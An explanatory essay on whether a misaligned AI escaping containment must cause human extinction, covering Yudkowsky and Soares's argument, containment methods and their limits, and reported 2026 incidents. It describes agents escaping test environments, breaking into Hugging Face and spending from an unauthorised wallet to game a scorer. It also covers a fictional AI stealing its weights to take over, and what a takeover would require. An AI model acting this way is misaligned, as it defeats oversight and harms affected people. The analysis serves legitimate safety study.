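# Whether failure to contain a misaligned AI necessarily leads to human extinction

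## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will kill everyone on Earth or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Developers have two broad ways to keep such a system from doing harm. The first is alignment, which means trying to give it goals they would endorse. The second, containment, limits what it can do regardless of its goals, for instance by isolating it from outside computers. If both fail, an AI with the wrong goals is acting freely in the world, and some writers hold that every human would then die.

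*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the strongest published statement of that view. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with methods "remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI remotely like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

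The thesis covers only a superintelligence built with techniques and understanding "remotely like" today's. It doesn't cover one built after decades of further science, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "not hopeless" because people can still choose not to build superintelligence. Careful readers could disagree about whether the thesis covers a company that first used weaker AIs to do a great deal of alignment research and then built a superintelligence on the results, since the company's understanding might no longer be "remotely like" today's. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats this approach as perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the needed techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust.

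Popular accounts start later, at the escape. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast page, describes the fear as a superintelligence that could "eventually break containment and destroy humanity". That phrase leaves out the steps between escape and destruction. Whether an escaped AI must destroy humanity is a narrower question than the one the book answers, because it assumes that the AI has the wrong goals and has escaped. Someone who expects alignment to succeed will reject the book's thesis but may still agree that an escaped, misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Others may expect escapes but think people will survive them.

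### Where the claim comes from

Most of the argument was in print by 2008. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence would largely determine what happened to everyone else, so somebody had to build a well-disposed AI correctly at the first attempt. An AI with other goals would not need to hate people to harm them, because it could use their atoms for something else. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He recommended assuming an all-powerful AI mainly as a conservative engineering test that exposes bad designs.

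By 2022 Yudkowsky was no longer guarded about the claim. That April Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity" and, as TIME reported in a 2023 profile, put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. *AGI Ruin*, published that June, lists Yudkowsky's reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would kill everyone. Much of the list rests on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, including those of weak AIs, but Yudkowsky argues that the first real failure of a powerful enough AI would kill the people who would have learned from it. Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, brought the claim to a general readership. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes its main passage, in which Yudkowsky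 calls the death of everyone "the obvious thing that would happen" and expects all other life on Earth to die as well. The book's thesis sentence mentions only people. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's reasoning has changed less since 2008 than the confidence with which Yudkowsky states it.

### The argument in four steps

Between an AI's escape and the last human death lie four steps:

1. Containment fails: a misaligned AI acts in the outside world beyond the limits its developers set.
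2. The uncontained AI gains control of the world.
3. The AI has a use for what humans depend on, and no sufficient reason to spare them.
4. No one survives.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the sequence with a fictional AI named Sable, whose story Kraus summarises. In step 1, Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and runs that copy where nobody is watching. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic self-replicating factories. By then humanity has lost the contest of step 2. Finally, Sable covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, taking up the land and sunlight that people need.

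The story doesn't require the AI to be malicious. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) relays the book's comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land. The comparison illustrates the motive in step 3 well, but it is weaker for step 4 because orangutans still exist.

Step 3 also assumes that misaligned AIs will be indifferent to humans, or nearly so. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity", giving no weight for or against human survival, would take the energy and matter that keep people alive. But an AI can have badly wrong goals without being indifferent. It might care about people slightly, or in some warped way that its developers would hate. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* states the assumption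 in two parts: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and the outcome depends on which step fails. An AI that escapes but never gains control may cause a terrible accident, perhaps with many deaths, but people still run the world afterward. An AI that gains control and has some reason to keep people leaves them alive but powerless. If it tries to use up everything but misses an island or a bunker, some people survive.

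The later steps of the argument have less support. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but calls the further claim about extinction "more controversial". Kraus's three unsettled questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. All three concern events up to the end of step 2. If Yudkowsky and Soares won the argument on all of them, they would have established that a misaligned AI ends up in charge, but would still have to show that it leaves nobody alive.

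### What the words cover

An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour go seriously against what its developers intended. People worry that this will happen because companies train these systems instead of writing their goals in. According to AI Frontiers, training begins with random weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts each of them slightly, billions of times over, until the outputs become good. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to the human taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food but, in the modern environment, also leads people to sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it.

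A misaligned AI is not necessarily a powerful one. Kraus mentions chatbots that occasionally encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts, which goes against their makers' intentions, but these chatbots couldn't conquer anything. Yudkowsky and Soares have much more capable systems in mind, though less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would already outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself at will, think faster and work around the clock.

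Containment failure means that an AI acts in the outside world beyond its developers' limits, whether or not anyone notices or stops it. The term therefore includes cases that don't lead to extinction, such as an AI that leaves its test environment for an hour before an engineer shuts it down. The dispute is about systems capable enough to make the later steps toward extinction plausible.

A takeover occurs when misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power that Earth's civilisation holds. Disempowerment is broader: humans lose control of their collective future, whether or not they survive. Every takeover disempowers humanity, but people could also gradually hand control to AIs that never seized it. Extinction is the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people would not be extinction, because 8.3 million would survive. Existential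 catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four bad outcomes. In extinction, human life ends. In near-extinction, the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means AIs become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Loss of control means AIs hold political power over humanity but may leave people much freedom in their personal lives. The paper counts any of the first three as humanity failing to "survive", but not loss of control alone.

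Three imagined futures show where the various definitions part company.

| Future | Takeover? | Disempowerment? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Counts as not surviving for Cappelen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs keep a few thousand people in a reserve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if permanent | Yes: near-extinction |
| Billions live on with no power over anything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if permanent | Yes: loss of autonomy |
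| AIs govern and people live freely | Only if misaligned AIs seized power | Yes | No | Disputed | No: loss of control |

The reserve is an old idea. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) opens with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets. Life in a reserve might be miserable, but it would refute the claim that everyone dies. It would even count as solving alignment by the standard of *AGI Ruin*: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Yudkowsky and Soares think the scenario improbable. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of the book's online supplement, they describe the human wish to preserve nature as a contingent quirk and expect AIs to have strange desires of their own instead.

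Extinction and existential catastrophe differ most when billions of people survive but are powerless, because humanity can lose its prospects without anyone dying. People who care mainly about the long-run future may regard this outcome as nearly as bad as extinction, but those who care mainly about their children being alive will not.

The world of free people under AI government is the hardest to classify. It is disempowerment by the definition above, but Cappelen and colleagues leave it out of their count of disasters. Sparrow argues that we should not want to live under such a master even if it is friendly. The boundary between this case and loss of autonomy is also unclear, because people who can choose their work and friends but can never remove their rulers still control their destiny in one sense but not in another.

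### What "doom" figures measure

These distinctions matter most when someone quotes a probability of AI disaster, or "P(doom)", because the term has no agreed definition. Cappelen and colleagues argue for a figure of at least 5 percent, but they include near-extinction and loss of autonomy, look ahead a few thousand years, and note that a stricter definition of doom would give a lower probability. *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by the campaign group PauseAI, warns that the term most often refers to AI taking over, that some people also count mass death from an engineered pathogen, social collapse or an AI-caused nuclear war, and that many give no time horizon. The essay *Varieties of Doom* even includes missing out on a future in which humanity defeats death and spreads among the stars.

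As long as extinction is one of the outcomes that a person counts as doom, the two probabilities are related by

P(extinction) = P(doom) × P(extinction | doom),

where the last term is a conditional probability: the chance of extinction given that some form of doom has occurred. Take someone who puts doom at 20 percent. If half of that person's doom scenarios end with nobody alive, the probability of extinction is 10 percent. If one in ten do, it is 2 percent. A bare doom figure is compatible with either, and with zero. For the question of what follows an AI's escape, the conditional term is the informative one, and people who publish doom figures often leave it out.

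### What "necessarily" could mean

Failure to contain a misaligned AI does not logically guarantee human extinction, and nobody argues that it does. If it did, describing a misaligned AI out of containment and people still alive would be a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in describing an AI that escapes and keeps people alive in a reserve, or one that an engineer shuts down an hour after it escapes. One coherent scenario of this kind is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity.

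The claim could instead mean that the laws of nature guarantee extinction. For example, surviving a fall into the Sun involves no contradiction, but physics rules it out. Defending this version requires showing that every misaligned AI that could physically exist would leave no one alive if it escaped. But the laws of nature allow a misaligned AI whose goals include keeping some humans alive, so this version fails too.

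Finally, extinction might be so likely that a sensible person ignores the exceptions. For example, people treat falling from an airliner without a parachute as fatal, even though a handful have survived it.

The claim's defenders intend this probabilistic sense. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky states that none of the argument is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, which they lack. That concession concerns whether alignment can be achieved. The essay is blunter about the consequences of failure, stating that an unaligned AI at a dangerous level of intelligence "kills everybody on Earth". Even there, the outcome depends on what the AI happens to want, and the book's supplement says only that AI is "unlikely" to care about us. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky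 once told the journalist Kevin Roose of a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him, which is a very high probability but not a claim of necessity in either of the stricter senses.

The book defends its confidence about machines that do not yet exist by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the opening examples: you can safely predict that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to track its molecules. AI Frontiers adds the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human with moves that no human can foresee. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) applies the lottery example to superintelligence. It argues that most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so not knowing which goals it will have is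 no reason to assume even odds of extinction.

It is true that uncertainty about details does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, but the lottery and ice comparisons lend less support to the number. Anyone can count the tickets in a lottery, and thermodynamics explains what happens to the ice. Nobody has a comparable count for the goals of a trained AI, and developers do not draw those goals at random. They select, however clumsily, for systems that behave well toward people. So even if a large majority of conceivable goals are bad, it does not directly follow that training is very likely to produce one of them.

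If the claim is read as one about probability, a story in which people survive is no longer enough to refute it, because the defenders already admit that such stories exist. A critic has to argue that survival is probable enough to take into account, and a defender has to argue that it is not. The sympathetic *Book Review* accepts the whole thesis after adding the word "probably" before "dies". That addition may change little for policy, since, as Kraus observes, even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, but it matters a great deal to whether the claim is true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction after an escape at 70 percent has good reason to want the AI stopped, but still denies that extinction necessarily follows.

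## What containment and restricted deployment can prevent

Containment acts on the first of the four steps. If it holds, an AI with terrible goals never gets to pursue them. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four methods from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: isolating the AI, making it depend on rewards that people control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous. Most of the debate is about isolation and how much of it a developer can accept.

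### A box, an oracle and a company model

A boxed AI runs on hardware that isn't connected to other computers or to machinery it could operate. In the strictest version, no information leaves the hardware either, so the AI can't copy itself elsewhere, order laboratory supplies or persuade anyone to do anything. But its owners would get no output from it, and few companies would pay for such a system. Practical proposals therefore let some information out, typically as text on a screen that a few operators read.

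A contained AI can still cause harm through output that people act on. For example, if it designs a cancer drug and a laboratory makes the drug, the AI has affected the outside world through people, without any direct connection to it. If those people can't work out what the molecule does, containment does little to protect against a harmful design.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle has no robots or bank accounts, so it can act only through people. It can still influence the people who read its answers, and how much that matters depends on the question. If a mathematician asks for a proof and a simple program checks every line, the mathematician doesn't have to trust the oracle,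 but a government that asks how to win a war has no such program to check the answer.

Owners of an oracle also give up speed. Somebody has to think of each question, read the answer and act on it, while a rival's AI does the whole job. Today's leading models already work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so their customers would find an oracle a step backward.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a stricter arrangement in which a second program, the judge, inspects each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. As long as the AI always finishes computing, no rejected answer can reach anyone. They admit that the hard part is writing the judge. For a superintelligence, it would have to recognise harmful plans that the judge's own programmers might not understand. The guarantee also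 covers only one answer at a time, and it no longer holds if someone runs the model in a loop as an agent.

The loosest arrangement is to use an AI only inside the company that developed it. By late 2026 the leading developers had models stronger than any they had released. Holding a model back keeps it away from criminals and terrorists and leaves the developer free to release it later, whereas a company can't recall weights it has published. But outside scientists and paying customers can't use the model, and independent researchers get fewer chances to find its faults.

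Restricting a model to internal use does much less to protect against misalignment. AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and a model doing that work may have access to the computers meant to contain it. An escape can also start during testing, as it did in 2026 when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments.

### The AI-box experiment

The oldest worry about the text channel is that the AI would persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI against people who said they couldn't imagine any argument that would move them. The two players typed to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay the gatekeeper for holding out. Nathan Russell let him out in the first game, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same in the second, with $20 at stake.

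Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games. The AI player may not offer real-world bribes or threats, and a trick doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and may not consult anyone. Neither player may reveal what they said. He wanted the secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and claim that it wouldn't have worked on them.

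People then began offering much larger stakes, up to $5,000. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped. That makes three releases in five games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later gatekeeper's account. But a commenter on *The hardcore AI box experiment* thought the game was "trivially easy to win as the Gatekeeper if you actually wanted to win".

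Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. They do show that ordinary human persuasion can change the mind of someone who has firmly resolved to say no. But two gatekeepers held out, and the transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference. The rules also forbid the obvious defences, such as ending the conversation or requiring several people to agree. But they forbid the AI from winning by handing over a dangerous blueprint that the gatekeeper fails to understand, which a real superintelligence might find easier than persuasion.

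The AI-box game also assumes that the developer wants to keep the AI contained. But companies now connect their models to the internet without any persuasion from the AI, because customers want agents that can go online.

### What the computability theorem proves

A keeper who can't be persuaded still has to know which of the AI's actions to allow. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in a 2021 journal paper that no procedure can determine this in general. They build on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

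Suppose that someone has written a program Harm(R, D), which always determines correctly whether running program R on input D would harm humans. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an act that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful act.
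4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I, for every T and every I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion is about all programs at once. A problem is undecidable when no single method answers every instance of it, but people may still be able to answer a particular instance. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. By 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, had settled all of them, although the general problem remains undecidable.

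Developers also choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues accept that the theorem holds for an arbitrary AI, but point out that engineers can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. Engineers could build an unlimited number of proven systems this way. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

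Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state a machine can reach is possible in principle but not in practice. A single megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A strategy that blocks every action prevents all the harm but doesn't meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. Their theorem rules out sorting harmful programs from harmless ones perfectly, but perfect sorting isn't necessary if operators are willing to block some harmless programs.

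Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such a keeper can still achieve. Watching a program eventually exposes any forbidden act, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the smaller set that the keeper must admit. The keeper then needs only a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

such that a computer can check whether a given program belongs to A. Operating systems already do this. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small add-on programs in the core of an operating system, admits the ones that it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that would have done no harm.

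Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs every day without proof of safety, and that nothing terrible happens. They doubt that the same confidence carries over to a superintelligence. Pérez-Acle's simulations give some support to both points. Among 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But Pérez-Acle also generated programs designed to defeat particular gatekeepers, and these succeeded against every gatekeeper that took a shortcut instead of simulating the full run. A misaligned superintelligence that writes its own code would be more like the designed programs than the random ones.

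*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes more broadly that no verifier can certify a general AI as safe over all inputs. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. It also relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which it takes to mean that any adequate formal system leaves some true statements about an AI's safety unprovable. Neither theorem shows that the AI a company builds will be one of the unprovable cases. An AI that can't be proven safe may still be contained, just as prisons hold most of their inmates without proof that escape is impossible.

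### Two arguments that an unreleased AI is still fatal

An AI can affect the world even if its developer doesn't release it. Thieves or a foreign government could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's monitoring. The AI could influence the staff who work with it, including the people who decide whether to release it. If the developer uses it internally, it could also leave flaws in the developer's software or shape the training of its successor.

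These routes show that an AI may not be contained even if its developer never releases it. Withholding it may still help, because each route requires something else to go wrong, such as a break-in, a credulous manager or a flaw that reviewers miss, and the developer can work to make each of those less likely. Even if one route succeeds, the later steps toward extinction still have to happen.

The second argument rests on the opposite assumption, that the withheld AI is good. If the first superintelligence determines everyone's fate, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, a developer who keeps a good one contained could let someone else's bad one determine it instead, so the developer has to release the good one.

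Three probabilities decide whether this works. Let p be the chance that the released AI kills everyone, q the chance that a rival's AI does so if the developer withholds its own, and r the rival risk that remains after a safe release. Releasing the AI carries a risk of p from the AI itself, and if people survive that, a further risk of r. Release lowers the total risk only if

p + (1 − p)r < q, which for r below 1 is the same as p < (q − r)/(1 − r).

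| Rival risk if withheld (q) | Rival risk after a safe release (r) | Release lowers the risk only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | never |

In the top row, a rival is certain to kill everyone and a safe release removes the danger completely. Under those assumptions, a developer should release an AI that has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, because extinction is certain otherwise. This recommendation comes entirely from assuming that the rival is certain to kill everyone. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of doing so and a safe release halved that chance, the developer would have to be about 89 percent sure that its AI was safe before releasing it.

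This calculation assumes that the developer must release the AI now or never. Suppose that releasing it today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that another year of testing would halve that risk but leave a 2 percent chance that a rival kills everyone in the meantime. If a safe release removes all later risk from rivals, waiting gives a total risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9 percent, which is lower than the risk of releasing today.

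The developer also has to estimate p without relying on the AI's assurances, because a misaligned AI would make the same case for its release as an aligned one. q depends partly on how many people believe the argument. If every leading company expects its rivals to release a lethal AI, each has a reason to hurry, which raises the risk the others face.

### How long oversight would have to last

Containing one AI for a year is easier than controlling every dangerous AI for as long as such systems exist. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which powerful, misaligned AIs are common and humanity survives only because people can reliably detect and disable the ones that would destroy it. They call this oversight and think it is unlikely to last for thousands of years.

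Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a regulation or a shutdown switch. Small risks also accumulate over time unless they are perfectly correlated. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year and each year is independent, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of lasting 3,000 years is about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years, people would have to keep the annual risk below about one in 28,000. Commercial pressure makes this harder, since companies tend to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

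The annual risk need not stay constant, because better AI can also help people build better safeguards. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year but halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 18 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone has a safeguard for them, and that over a long enough period these dangerous intervals will add up to a high probability of destruction. Such intervals are plausible for the next few capabilities. Over millennia, though, the risk adds up this way only if the intervals keep recurring without becoming much shorter or less severe, and they give little reason to expect that.

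Their model treats oversight as the last of four layers of protection, so they assess it on the assumption that alignment has already failed. In practice, oversight may also be needed only temporarily, because people could rely on it while they work out how to build aligned systems and then retire the misaligned ones. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 3 percent over 30 years.

And since they count more than extinction as destruction, even a complete breakdown of oversight could leave people alive.

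### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

If an AI failure is bound to come, delaying it might be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Safety*, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Likewise, a safeguard that prevents accidents today lets developers move on to stronger systems, so the first serious failure comes when AI can do more damage.

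The argument depends on three factual premises: that a failure will certainly occur, that a failure is worse in expectation if the AI is more powerful at the time, and that safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure. The third premise isn't true of every precaution. For example, sterilising scalpels doesn't lead surgeons to build more dangerous ones.

An optimist would deny the first premise, arguing that safety may improve faster than danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety, unlike damage, requires precision. They compare it to darts, where a bullseye a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard to hit, while almost any wild throw will break something. The comparison explains why perfect safety is hard, but it doesn't show that failure is certain.

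Other critics would accept that safety failures will happen and try to reduce the harm they cause. The paper replies that reversing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that no one can bring back the dead. But it allows that some measures both make failures less likely and limit the damage when they occur. Containment partly does this by limiting what a failing AI can reach, but it may also reassure a company enough to build a more powerful AI.

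A third reply is that containment should be judged by the harm it prevents, not by the size of the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can protect only the village. They should plainly protect it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Likewise, if an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, people should prevent whatever smaller disasters they can first.

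Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that the example works only because the later attacks are certain. With AI, they say, nobody can be certain that Armageddon will come whatever people do, since a superintelligence might ignore humans as humans ignore ants. Their paper is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that some deadly failure will occur, but it does not treat extinction as that failure's inevitable result.

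A lot depends on whether an early accident would stop companies from developing more capable AI, since they might resume work the next day. If an accident killed 10,000 people but lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that reduction would save about 8.3 million lives in expectation. But an accident could also raise the chance of extinction, for instance if governments responded by racing to control the technology.

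Accidents and other harms have only sometimes stopped or slowed a technology. *AI Survival Stories* cites the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which held back nuclear power in the United States. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, and neither has led to a general ban. For an AI accident to lead to a ban, the paper suggests, people would have to blame the AI clearly and believe that no small change could have prevented the accident. The company responsible will usually propose such a change, which makes a ban less likely.

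## Whether an AI that escapes would gain control of the world

The second step of the argument is that an uncontained AI gains control of the world. For years people could test this claim only against thought experiments. Since 2026 they have also been able to examine well-documented escapes, although the systems involved were much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### The escapes of 2026

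On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI dated the first activity to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. According to The Decoder, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

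The agents were trying to cheat on a test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to it. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, later reviewed the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each working on its own task, traded tips on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

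Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. The known damage was limited. The agents obtained credentials, some internal datasets and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. OpenAI then shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack.

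More cases followed, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 of them. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June but came to light months later. In one, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had never given it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in mid-August and told the government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

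Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models didn't break out of anything, because a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet while their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its assignment in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations.

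### A warning shot or a zealous test-taker

Soares told reporters that people should take the July attack as "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, did not think the AI had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, took a middle position. He accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals.

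Woodward is probably right about the motive, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, isn't malicious either. The July agents behaved like Sable on a small scale when they collected credentials and internet access to pass a test. But their goal was narrow, and controlling a government would do little to help them find test answers. So the attack is good evidence that current training can produce systems that break rules to get what a task requires, but much weaker evidence that such systems will seek unlimited power.

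Some sceptics suspected that OpenAI was using the incident to promote its models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out to ABC News that investors read OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. That is a fair reason to distrust how the company describes its models. But the attack was not a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face had reported it before anyone knew that OpenAI was behind it.

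In these cases, containment was inadequate, but people stopped the agents that escaped. This shows that containment failure does not by itself cause extinction. Because none of these systems was superintelligent or trying to seize power, the cases don't show what would happen if a far more capable AI escaped and tried to take over.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report.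 If they are right, the finding of low risk can't be assumed to hold for more capable models, and the risk has to be assessed again for each new generation.

### What a takeover would require

To gain control of the world, an escaped AI would need computing power, money, enough concealment to keep operating, a way to act on the physical world, and an advantage over both human defenders and other AIs.

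The July agents fell furthest short on computing power. Their actions reached the outside world, but there is no report that the models copied their own weights anywhere, so OpenAI could still switch them off. To survive a shutdown by its developer, an AI has to run on someone else's chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, assessed the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AIs that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them robust.

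An escaped AI would also need money for chips. If each copy needs eight chips that rent for $2 an hour each, running one copy for a year costs about $140,000, and running 10,000 copies costs about $1.4 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because one set of chips can serve many copies at once. An AI could earn the money through online work, or steal it. In 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in one theft, enough to run the 10,000 copies for a year. But money on that scale isn't enough to gain control of the world, since North Korea has not come close to doing so.

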